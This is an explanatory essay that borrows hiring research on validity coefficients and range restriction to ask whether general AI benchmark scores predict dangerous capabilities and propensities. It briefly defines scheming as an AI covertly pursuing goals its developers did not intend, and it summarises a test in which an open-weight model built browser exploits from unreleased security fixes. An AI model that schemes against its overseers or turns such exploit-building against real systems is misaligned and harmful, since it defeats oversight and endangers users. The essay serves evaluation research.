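# What personnel selection research implies for predicting dangerous AI capabilities from general scores

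## What does hiring research have to do with dangerous AI capabilities?

Personnel selection research studies how employers choose among applicants and how well each method predicts job performance. Much of it concerns tests of general ability. For about a century, psychologists have measured how closely people's scores on these tests correlate with how well they do their jobs. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They can look up a single score for a model's overall ability, and they want to use it to predict whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack or is likely to deceive the company that runs it.

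Employers and AI developers can both get a general score easily, but the specific outcome they care about takes a lot of work to observe. An employer finds out how good an electrician is by paying and supervising one for months. An AI developer finds out what a model can do to a computer network by building a realistic network and letting the model attack it. Both have to make some decisions before they see the results. If the general score predicted the outcome well enough, they could skip much of this work.

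A general score can rank AI models correctly without showing whether the best of them meets a particular standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks regularly done at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the tests took more work than most standard benchmarks. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index.

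### Predictors, criteria and correlations

Psychologists call the score used to make a forecast the predictor, and the outcome being forecast the criterion. For example, an employer might use an ability test score as the predictor and a supervisor's rating a year later as the criterion. The correlation between two sets of numbers, written *r*, measures how closely they follow a straight line. It is 1 when they fit a rising line perfectly, −1 when they fit a falling line perfectly, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. The validity coefficient is the correlation between a predictor and a criterion.

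People can easily read too much into a correlation. Suppose a company rates its employees on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. An applicant scores one standard deviation above average on the company's test. If test scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the best forecast of the applicant's rating is 50 + 10*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two. The actual ratings of applicants with that score vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − *r*²), which is the spread the test doesn't explain.

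| Validity coefficient | Forecast rating | Unexplained standard deviation | Chance of an above-average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 52 | 9.8 | 58% |
| .5 | 55 | 8.7 | 72% |
| .9 | 59 | 4.4 | 98% |

Without a test, the forecast would be 50 and the standard deviation 10. A coefficient of .5 therefore reduces the uncertainty about one person by only 13%, and even a coefficient of .9 leaves more than 40% of it.

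Weak predictors can be useful in hiring, because an employer who fills hundreds of posts gains a little on average from each. The developer of a dangerous model can't rely on such an average. For someone who scores one standard deviation below average, the chance of an above-average rating is 42% if the correlation between score and rating is .2, 28% if it is .5 and 2% if it is .9. An employer who turns that person away loses a good worker and probably never finds out. A developer who skips a safety test because a model's general score is low could similarly miss a dangerous capability, and the mistake may harm many other people.

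### General scores for people and for models

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the English psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. Psychologists call what these tests measure in common general mental ability (GMA), and they usually estimate it with a composite score from several tests. The composite reflects a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for the correlations among many tests but need not be a single cause. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, pointed out that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on its own sample of many small, independent abilities. GMA predicts job performance, though psychologists dispute how strongly.

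A general AI score is a single number that combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One common score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI likens to an IQ test. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value to its expected result, and it infers each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high.

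The other score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which chooses the weights itself. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October sorts nine evaluations into four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Claude Fable 5.2 leads here too, with 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Looking up the score costs little, but running that model costs $26.54 per index task.

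Both indexes hide a good deal of variation. When the October version of the Intelligence Index came out, six different models led its nine evaluations. The following month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place, five points above GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports no gain on the company's separate index for coding agents. The ECI has similar cases. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. Epoch also cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, which is a worry if that field is harmful.

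### Dangerous capabilities and propensities

A dangerous capability is a skill that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test by Epoch in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human input, it worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users and produced web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed on Chrome, though Epoch thinks better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

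GLM 5.3 is well below the top of the general rankings. In October Artificial Analysis gave it 32 points, compared with 58 for the leader and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. One case cannot establish or refute a correlation, and models with higher scores may well do the same job faster. But this case does rule out the assumption that only the highest-scoring models need watching.

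Another dangerous capability is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources and runs working copies of itself without human help. Testing this on the open internet would be irresponsible, so evaluators have to use a substitute criterion, such as success in a sealed test environment. Hiring researchers make a similar compromise when they use a supervisor's rating instead of measuring the work directly.

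Evaluators want to know about a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. Propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do, under stated conditions. Scheming, for example, means covertly pursuing a goal that developers or users did not intend. A model needs certain skills to scheme successfully, but whether it schemes depends on its propensity.

General AI scores mostly measure capability, although the Artificial Analysis index gives 5% of its weight to one propensity, which is how readily a model guesses at factual questions when it does not know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the whole index but had a hallucination rate of 59% on that measure when Artificial Analysis ran it at maximum effort. Guessing is very different from scheming, but it is a propensity, and the model's general score would not have revealed it.

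### The comparison, part by part

| | Hiring | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what takes the test | Applicants | Models, each at a particular setting |
| Predictor | Ability test or GMA composite | Benchmark or general AI score |
| Criterion | Job performance, often as a supervisor rates it | Result on a dangerous-capability test, or rate of scheming under test |
| Decision | Whom to hire | Whether to deploy a model, and with what safeguards |
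| Error to fear most | Hiring someone who cannot do the job | Deploying a dangerous model that looked harmless |

These pairings are an analogy proposed here, not a research finding. They assume that a general AI score ranks models in a reasonably stable order, and that a model's behavior in a test environment resembles its behavior outside it. The desired outcome in the bottom row is also reversed, because an employer hopes that a high score means success on the criterion, whereas an evaluator would be relieved to see the model fail.

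AI evaluators can borrow methods from hiring researchers, who choose the outcome they want to predict (the criterion), measure it separately from the predictor, and calculate how well the predictor forecasts it. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants first and record their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with performance ratings from about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, but current employees have already been selected and tend to be more alike than applicants are. An evaluator who compares benchmark results and danger tests for models already on the market is doing something closer to a concurrent study.

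The coefficients from hiring research, however, don't transfer to language models. A validity coefficient applies to a particular kind of group, test and outcome, so a figure for electricians or clerks gives no estimate of how well the ECI forecasts autonomous replication among language models. Evaluators have to measure that on the models themselves, which are difficult to study in this way.

### Where the comparison is weakest

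There are few AI models to study. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* counts 240 on the index. Suppose evaluators put 20 of those through a replication test and find a correlation of .5 with the general score. The standard 95% confidence interval would run from .07 to .77, so the general score could be a nearly worthless predictor or a very good one. With all 240 models and the same correlation, the interval would run from .40 to .59.

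Even that calculation overstates the information in the data, because it treats models as independent, when developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* has some tentative evidence of this. After removing the main dimension from a large set of benchmark scores, the analysis found a weaker one, of borderline statistical significance, associated with strength on agent tasks and weakness in vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Twenty models from four companies may therefore provide much less information than 20 unrelated applicants would.

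Developers also train models towards the tests on purpose. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school drilling a student for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Epoch AI concedes that its index can overestimate some models for this reason, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers, which makes it harder to train towards. Job applicants practise for tests too, but a developer can go much further by paying for separate gains in coding, mathematics and science in the same year. Scores on those skills would then rise together because the developer had paid to improve each one, and a dangerous skill that nobody had paid for might not rise with them.

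A subtler difficulty concerns error. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, want AI evaluation to borrow from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, but they argue that current AI systems break assumptions that are fairly reasonable for people. Classical test theory, the oldest framework in that field, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

observed score = true score + error

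The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability, so it cancels out over enough questions. For AI models, Jo and Wilson add further terms to the equation for the phrasing of a question, technical settings, and the surrounding context. Each can push results consistently in one direction, and asking more questions in the same way will not remove that bias. Technical settings alone can change a score substantially. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, a gap almost as wide as the one between GLM 5.3 and the October leader. A job applicant has more or less one ability score, but a model has a range of them, so an evaluator has to decide which one to use in the forecast.

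Finally, both the models and the tests keep changing. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on the ECI when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and has since dropped to 61st of 240. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. It estimates that as models improve, benchmarks typically stop being useful within one to three years, and replacing them can change how models compare. When Artificial Analysis moved to its October version, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader went from 3 points to 12. An employer who validates a test this year can expect next year's applicants to be similar, but an evaluator who measures a correlation on today's models will usually want to apply it to a model stronger than any in the sample.

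## How well does general mental ability predict job performance?

The three main estimates published since 1998 come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The standard estimate in 1998 was a validity coefficient of .51. Researchers who reanalysed the evidence in 2022 lowered it to .31, and a team that looked only at studies from this century found .22.

Much of the disagreement is about how much to adjust the observed correlations between test scores and job performance, whose averages lie between .16 and .28. Nearly all researchers accept some upward adjustment, because errors in performance ratings and a narrow range of people in the studies both make a test look less predictive than it is.

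| Published | Evidence | Mean observed correlation | Corrected estimate | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Medium-complexity jobs, from a database of 515 jobs | .28 | .51 | 72% |
| 2022 | 884 studies, 88,894 people | .24 | .31 | 63% |
| 2023 | 153 samples from this century, 40,740 people | .16 | .22 | 59% |

As in the earlier table of forecasts, the last column is for an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test.

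### Where the figure of .51 came from

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reviewed 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees, from ability tests to handwriting analysis. Schmidt and Hunter gave special status to tests of general mental ability (GMA), partly because they are cheap and work for applicants who have never done the job. By 2023, the article had more than 6,500 citations.

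The .51 came from Hunter's earlier work for the US Department of Labor. He used studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests developed by the US Employment Service. The studies covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. In most, researchers tested people who already had the job and asked supervisors to rate their work on a standard form. Hunter sorted the jobs by complexity, and his corrected estimates differed greatly between levels.

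| Type of job | Corrected validity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | .58 |
| Complex technical | .56 |
| Medium complexity | .51 |
| Semi-skilled | .40 |
| Unskilled | .23 |

Schmidt and Hunter used the middle figure, .51, because medium-complexity jobs make up 62% of all jobs. The average correlation Hunter observed in this group was .28, so nearly half of the .51 came from corrections. Their article gives only the corrected figure.

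### Correcting for errors in the ratings

Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. Some of that disagreement is random error, and random error in a criterion lowers its correlation with any predictor. Researchers call this criterion unreliability. They usually measure it by correlating the ratings that two supervisors give to the same group of employees. The result, the reliability, would be 1 if the supervisors agreed perfectly. To estimate what the correlation would be without the error, researchers divide by the square root of the reliability:

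corrected *r* = observed *r* / √reliability

Suppose a company finds a correlation of .25 between test scores and ratings, and the reliability of the ratings is .60. Dividing .25 by the square root of .60 (about .77) gives a corrected correlation of about .32. This estimates how well the test predicts performance measured without random error, but the correlation with one supervisor's rating is still .25.

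The answer depends on how reliable researchers assume job performance ratings are. Hunter used a reliability of .60, other meta-analysts have used .52, and the US National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the GATB in 1989 preferred .80. An observed correlation of .25 becomes .28 with a reliability of .80 and .35 with a reliability of .52. Because a lower reliability produces a larger correction, the higher figure is the more cautious choice. Reliability also varies with the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite averages of .46 for managers and .61 for other employees.

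Counts of a worker's output also contain measurement error. When researchers recorded how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute, the cashiers' speeds in one week correlated .80 with their speeds in another. Averaging over four weeks raised the reliability to .95.

### Correcting for range restriction

If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores differ little, and other factors have more influence on their performance ratings. The test then looks like a poor predictor, even if it would separate good applicants from bad ones quite well. AI evaluators may face a similar problem when they compare only models released close together.

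Researchers describe the narrowing with the U-ratio, the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the employees studied. A U-ratio of 1 means no restriction. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 and employees' scores have one of 10, the U-ratio is 1.5. The best-known correction is Case II, from a 1949 textbook by the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

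corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

The top of the fraction increases the correlation in proportion to the U-ratio, and the bottom keeps the result from exceeding 1. For the company above, which starts from .32 after the correction for rating errors, the formula gives these results:

| U-ratio | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | .32 |
| 1.1 | .35 |
| 1.49 | .45 |

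Researchers usually calculate the reliability from employees who have already been selected, so they correct for rating errors before they correct for range restriction. Reversing the order would change the last row slightly, to .46.

Hunter followed the same two steps. He divided his observed .28 by the square root of .60, which gives .36. He then corrected for range restriction using an estimated U-ratio of about 1.5, which raised .36 to .51. (Case II gives .50 from these rounded figures.) The range correction therefore added .15, about twice as much as the correction for rating errors. The recent dispute is mainly about whether he was right to add it.

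### Direct and indirect restriction

Range restriction is direct if an employer selects people on the test alone. It is indirect if the employer selects them on something that correlates with the test, such as an interview. Direct restriction is very rare because most employers combine several kinds of information, including managers' unquantified impressions.

Indirect restriction can be much weaker. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much different hiring methods would narrow the spread of test scores. In the table below, the standard deviation of scores among applicants is 1, and the test measures ability without error.

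| Basis for hiring | Standard deviation if the top half get jobs | Standard deviation if the top 5% get jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself | .60 | .37 |
| A measure that correlates .9 with the test | .69 | .55 |
| A measure that correlates .7 with the test | .83 | .76 |
| A measure that correlates .5 with the test | .92 | .89 |
| A measure that correlates .3 with the test | .97 | .96 |

Hiring the top half of applicants on the test alone produces a U-ratio of 1 / .60, or 1.67, but hiring the top half on an interview that correlates .5 with the test produces a U-ratio of only 1.09. Being much more selective on the interview changes this little. Measurement error in the test slightly further weakens the effect of selection on the U-ratio.

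Sackett and colleagues conclude that indirect range restriction has a large effect only if the basis for hiring correlates about .70 or more with the test. They looked for correlations between ability tests and other hiring methods and found none much above .50. Interviews, for instance, correlate .30 to .38 with ability.

The correlation can still exceed .70 in two situations. In the first, the employer used the test as one part of a larger assessment. For example, if the test correlates .25 with one other measure, it correlates .79 with the average of the two. In the second, the employer used one ability test to hire people and later tried out another on the same employees, perhaps because it was changing suppliers.

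Case II assumes direct restriction. When restriction is indirect, Case II tends to correct too little for a given U-ratio, and researchers have other formulas for this. An overestimated U-ratio would inflate the result even more in those formulas than in Case II.

### The argument that researchers overcorrected

A researcher who combines hundreds of studies rarely knows how restricted each one was. The usual solution is to take the average U-ratio from the few studies that report one and apply it to every study. Sackett and colleagues argue that those few are not typical of the rest. Calculating a U-ratio requires the spread of scores among applicants, which normally only studies of applicants provide. In many of those studies, the employer used the test to choose people, so the restriction could be severe. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested current employees, whom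 employers had usually chosen in some other way. The meta-analyses therefore corrected for a large restriction in studies that probably had little.

A European meta-analysis from 2003 covered 120 studies of ability tests but had U-ratios, which divide the spread of scores among applicants by the spread among those hired, for only 20. The average ratio was 1.61. Statistical corrections raised the observed correlation between test scores and job performance from .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

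The researchers had calculated more than half of those U-ratios from the share of applicants hired rather than by measuring spread. This method assumes that employers considered only the test. Sackett and colleagues use SAT data from 174 colleges and universities to show how misleading this can be. On average, these schools made offers to 62% of applicants, which would have given a U-ratio of 1.54 if they had considered only the SAT. The actual average was 1.2, because colleges consider other things too.

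The GATB studies had no scores from applicants for particular jobs, so Hunter based his U-ratio on the spread of scores among employees in all the jobs combined. In 1989, the National Academy of Sciences committee objected that scores probably vary more among employees in 515 different jobs than among applicants for one of them. Sackett and a co-author later found that the spread of scores was 10% smaller, on average, among applicants for a particular job than among applicants for all jobs together.

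But a 10% adjustment is not enough to explain a U-ratio of 1.5. No employer in the GATB studies used the test scores to decide whom to hire, so any range restriction had to be indirect. To produce a U-ratio of 1.5, employers would have had to hire only the top 5% of applicants on a measure that correlated .80 with the GATB. Sackett and colleagues found it implausible that most of the employers had selected this way.

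They therefore applied what they call the principle of conservative estimation, which is to make no correction for range restriction without a sound basis for estimating it, and to accept that the result is probably a little low. They still recommend using the correction formulas when the necessary data exist.

### How the estimate fell to .31

The 2022 estimate combines four sets of studies, weighted by the number of people in each. Sackett and colleagues corrected all four for rating errors and none for range restriction.

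| Studies | People | Observed correlation | Corrected for rating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 earlier GATB studies | 38,620 | .25 | .32 |
| 264 later GATB studies | 38,251 | .21 | .27 |
| 93 European studies | 9,554 | .29 | .40 |
| 12 British studies | 2,469 | .22 | .28 |
| All 884 | 88,894 | .24 | .31 |

Most of the fall from .51 to .31 comes from dropping the range correction, which lowers Hunter's estimate to .36. Including jobs at every level of complexity, instead of only the middle level, lowers the figure for the earlier GATB studies to .32. Adding the other three sets of studies lowers it to .31.

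Sackett and colleagues also checked how much other assumptions could raise the estimate. It was .34 with the most indirect range restriction they considered plausible on average, .33 with a criterion reliability of .52 instead of .60, and .36 with both changes.

The lower figure means that an employer who already uses other selection methods gains less from adding an ability test. Sackett's group combined ability tests with five other predictors, including structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions. With the older estimates, removing the ability test lowered the combination's validity coefficient from .66 to .46. With the newer estimates, it fell only from .61 to .56, because several tests designed for particular jobs now have higher estimates than GMA.

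Many practitioners welcomed the new figures because they had never found correlations near .51 in their own companies. Their experience is only weak evidence that the new figures are right, because a test that predicts applicants' performance well can still show a low correlation among employees if their scores fall in a narrow range.

### What the critics dispute

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), a critique published in the same journal as the 2022 article, sets out conditions under which range restriction can be substantial even among current employees. A second reply, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023), objects that leaving out the correction treats every study as if it had no restriction, which a lack of good data does not establish. It points out that U-ratios are typically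 about 1.3 to 1.4 for cognitive tests, compared with roughly 1.1 for personality tests.

Both sides have looked for evidence in studies that compare current employees with applicants. If range restriction were much weaker among employees, their observed correlations should be higher. Oh and his co-authors cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues, which found roughly equal correlations in the two kinds of study. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, respond that this omits part of Schmitt's findings. The average correlation for ability tests was .34 among current employees, .30 among applicants when employers ignored the test scores, and .26 among applicants when employers used the scores to choose people. One would expect the lowest figure if using the test narrows the range of scores. However, these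 averages come from different studies, and the jobs and ratings may have differed.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, make the most forceful case against the new estimate. They argue that Hunter used real data. The GATB manual gives the standard deviation of test scores in every sample, and these were much smaller than in the working population. In their view, Sackett's group dismissed this evidence because it did not fit a theory about how employers hire. Even without a hiring test, the range of scores could narrow for many reasons, such as companies dismissing some workers during probation, promoting others out of the job, or losing strong candidates who turn down offers.

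This is a good objection to relying on theory alone, but later data also give smaller U-ratios than Hunter's. Sackett and colleagues repeated his method on the later GATB studies, which followed the same procedures as the earlier ones. After reducing the spread of the pooled scores by 10%, they found a U-ratio of only 1.06. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reports a U-ratio of about 1.3 for the earlier studies, based on hundreds of the original technical reports. The same 10% reduction lowers that to about 1.16.

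The calculations below put each of these figures into Case II to show how much the result depends on them. They start from .36, Hunter's figure for medium-complexity jobs, corrected for rating errors.

| Source of the U-ratio | U-ratio | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No range correction | 1 | .36 |
| Later GATB studies, with 10% reduction | 1.06 | .38 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, with 10% reduction | 1.16 | .41 |
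| Salgado and Moscoso, as reported | 1.30 | .45 |
| Hunter, with 10% reduction | 1.34 | .46 |
| Hunter, as reported | 1.49 | .50 |

Using a formula for indirect restriction would raise every figure except the first. Ones and Viswesvaran themselves are willing to accept the 10% reduction. For medium-complexity jobs in the twentieth century, an estimate of about .40 seems easier to defend than .51, because it draws on the original reports and allows for the narrower spread among applicants for a single job. It is also higher than the .36 obtained without correction, so the critics are probably right that the 2022 method gives a figure somewhat too low, though the error looks smaller than Hunter's.

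Ones and Viswesvaran also reject the principle of conservative estimation. They write that conservative estimates are "by definition biased estimates" and that researchers should aim for the most accurate figure. Employers comparing hiring methods have reason to agree, because using a cautious estimate for one method and a fully corrected estimate for another could lead them to rank the methods in the wrong order.

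### Which people should the estimate describe?

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's choice of comparison group. State unemployment offices used the GATB to advise people about careers and refer them to employers. These people had not applied for one particular job, and Cucina and Hayes think they probably resembled the national workforce. If so, the spread of ability in that workforce is the right one to use. Cucina and Hayes accept that the correlation may be lower for a company choosing among its own applicants, at least when supervisors' ratings are the measure of performance. They report higher correlations for hands-on tests of job skills.

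The two sides are partly answering different questions. A careers adviser wants to know how well a test predicts performance among everyone who might take up a job, while an employer wants to know how well it does so among applicants. Applicants usually vary less in ability, so the correlation among them will be lower even if ability affects the work in the same way. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, support using the applicant group for hiring. They trace some of the overprediction to researchers who used national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants. If local figures are missing, Oh, Mendoza and Le would still use national ones, but only after reducing them to match the applicants for a particular job.

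Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select on ability even when they give no test. They ask for qualifications, which reflect ability to some extent, and hold interviews in which quick thinking helps. People also tend to move towards jobs that suit their abilities. The employees in any one job are therefore more alike in ability than the general population, even before a researcher tests them.

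Cucina and Hayes, who are on the same side of the dispute, give reasons to doubt that this explains Hunter's figure. They reviewed the jobs in the GATB studies and concluded that most were entry-level. Only 4% of the studies covered jobs that required a degree. Cucina and Hayes also think people are unlikely to have sorted themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly. They know of no solid explanation for such a large restriction.

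Kulikowski also objects that the old and new estimates cover different jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's .51 is for medium-complexity work, while the new .31 includes simple jobs, in which GMA predicts performance less well. He is right that the two are not directly comparable, but the effect of job complexity is modest. For the earlier GATB studies, including every level of complexity lowers the estimate from .36 to .32, a smaller drop than the .15 from removing the range correction.

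Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023), goes further than either side, calling it dubious to use corrected figures for selection at all. Sackett and colleagues reply that employers need to know how well a test works among applicants, and that a correlation among current employees will understate this if their test scores span a narrower range.

### Results from this century

All the GATB studies behind the .51 are at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett coauthored, tested whether the relationship still holds by combining 153 samples from the current century, with a total of 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16. Correcting all the studies for rating errors, and the studies of applicants for range restriction as well, raised it to .22. An earlier version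 with 113 studies gave .23, the figure that appears in the 2023 article by Sackett and colleagues.

This drop is visible before any correction, unlike the one from .51 to .31. The observed average was .25 in the earlier GATB studies, .21 in the later ones and .16 in the recent ones. Range restriction may have become more severe, for example if employers now screen more strictly for education, but it would have to be extreme to bring the recent result back to .51. With a criterion reliability of .60, Case II would need a U-ratio of about 2.8, meaning that employees' scores would vary only about a third as much as applicants'.

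Sackett's group suggests that jobs have changed. Manufacturing has shrunk and teamwork has grown, so supervisors may now give more weight to cooperation and less to the amount and quality of individual output. If general ability affects cooperation less than output, it will predict the overall rating less well. Critics doubt this explanation. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that new technology and faster change make ability more important at work. Cucina and Hayes call it a paradox that the estimates have fallen as jobs have become more complex, since Hunter found the highest correlations in the most complex jobs.

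No study has directly tested either explanation. A test would need to compare similar jobs from both periods, using ratings that separate individual work from cooperation. A job can become more complex while its supervisors put more weight on teamwork, and these changes would push the correlation in opposite directions.

Ones and Viswesvaran also worry that the recent studies are a biased sample. Psychologists already believed by 2000 that ability tests worked, so researchers may have published mainly surprising results, or studies meant to show that a new test adds predictive power to an ability test. Sackett and colleagues checked the second possibility by comparing studies that found added predictive power with studies that looked for it but didn't find it, and with studies that didn't look for it. The average correlations did not differ. Unpublished studies from consultants also did not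 differ significantly from published ones. These results make a strong bias less likely, though the team had not finished the analysis when it described them.

### Why one average is not enough

Estimates for GMA vary from study to study and from review to review. For the .31 estimate, the standard deviation across studies was .14, even after Sackett and colleagues removed the variation they expected from small samples and differences in rating error. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, 80% of the coefficients lie between .13 and .49. A company could find that the test hardly predicts performance in its jobs, or that it works almost as well as Schmidt and Hunter claimed. For the recent studies, the average is .22 and the standard deviation is .11, so the 80% range is .08 to .36.

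Schmidt and Hunter showed that much of the variation in a test's validity from one study to another was chance, because a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. Until the late 1970s, most psychologists had attributed this variation to subtle features of each workplace, since results differed even when the same test was used in similar jobs. Schmidt and Hunter concluded that the real variation was usually small and might be zero, even across different kinds of jobs. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Hunter's own estimates of validity, which range from .23 for unskilled work to .58 for professionals and managers.

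Some of the remaining variation may come from the studies' methods. Ones and Viswesvaran point out that uncorrected differences in range restriction will make studies' results differ even if the test works equally well everywhere. Studies also measure job performance differently. One company may ask supervisors for a single overall rating, while another adds up scores for output, cooperation and rule-breaking. Reports often omit what a rating included, so researchers cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the jobs and how much from the rating forms.

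Sackett and colleagues therefore advise employers to use the averages to decide which methods are worth trying, not to forecast results at a particular company. An employer can run its own study, but a small one would give an imprecise estimate. If the true correlation between test scores and performance ratings at a company were .25, and the company tested 55 employees, the correlation it found would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about .13. It could easily find a correlation of .12 or .38.

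## Does general ability predict what people can do better than what they will do?

"Job performance" can mean how well people carry out the main tasks of a job, how hard they work from week to week, how much they help colleagues, or whether they break the rules. General mental ability (GMA) predicts some of these much better than others. In one large US Army study, it correlated .65 with one measure of performance and .15 with another. The dispute over range restriction was mostly about supervisors' overall ratings, which mix these outcomes in proportions that researchers rarely know.

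### Maximum and typical performance

Maximum performance is the level people reach when they try as hard as they can, usually for a short time while someone watches. Typical performance is how well they work on average over a longer period. The distinction comes from Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli's 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, which measured typical performance as their scanning speed over four weeks. A timed trial in front of a manager would measure maximum performance.

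The psychologist Lee Cronbach had already made a similar distinction between ability tests, which measure the best a person can do, and personality questionnaires, which ask how they usually behave. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) connects this distinction with the later work on jobs. One would therefore expect ability tests to predict maximum performance better than typical performance. Sackett and colleagues explain that typical performance depends on effort as well as knowledge, so ability should account for less of it.

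They advise employers to decide whether they want to predict maximum or typical performance. A company with good training, leadership and culture may already get work close to people's best, so it can select for maximum performance. A company without these has more reason to select for typical performance.

### What the US Army found

In the 1980s, an Army research programme called Project A collected about 270 measures of each soldier's performance, including written tests of job knowledge, ratings by supervisors and peers, administrative records and hands-on tests. In a hands-on test, a soldier does a set task, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer records on a checklist whether each step is correct. In *Selection Validation, Differential Prediction, Validity Generalization, and Classification Efficiency*, Oppler, McCloy and colleagues list 4,039 soldiers with complete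 data from the first round, in nine jobs ranging from infantryman to administrative specialist.

The researchers grouped the measures into five factors. Core technical proficiency and general soldiering proficiency came largely from hands-on and written tests. The other three, which were effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing, came mainly from ratings and records. The researchers also estimated a "method factor" for the ratings, meaning whatever the ratings had in common because they were all ratings. Cucina and Hayes quote these validity coefficients from a 1990 report on the project:

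| Outcome | GMA | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| General soldiering proficiency | .65 | .25 |
| Core technical proficiency | .63 | .26 |
| Ratings method factor | .15 | .18 |

The GMA column includes a correction for range restriction. Without it, the first two figures are .47 and .43.

Random error in the ratings cannot explain the gap. The .15 is not corrected for unreliability in the ratings, but correcting it would not raise it much. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, cite meta-analyses that put the reliability of job performance ratings between .50 and .60. With a reliability of .50, .15 becomes .21. Other researchers have proposed a reliability of only .25, which Oh and Le consider much too low. Even that would raise the coefficient only to .30, less than half of the figure for core technical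 proficiency.

The contrast between .65 and .15 probably still exaggerates how much better GMA predicts ability to do the work than everyday performance. GMA was measured with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten written tests that the US military uses to screen applicants and assign them to jobs. Both proficiency scores also included written tests, so soldiers who were good at written tests would have had an advantage on both the predictor and the criterion. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a review of the military studies, found that the entrance tests predicted written tests of job knowledge better than hands-on performance in all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs it compared. The .15 also needs careful interpretation, because a method factor isn't the same as a supervisor's overall judgement of a soldier.

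### Results from hands-on tests alone

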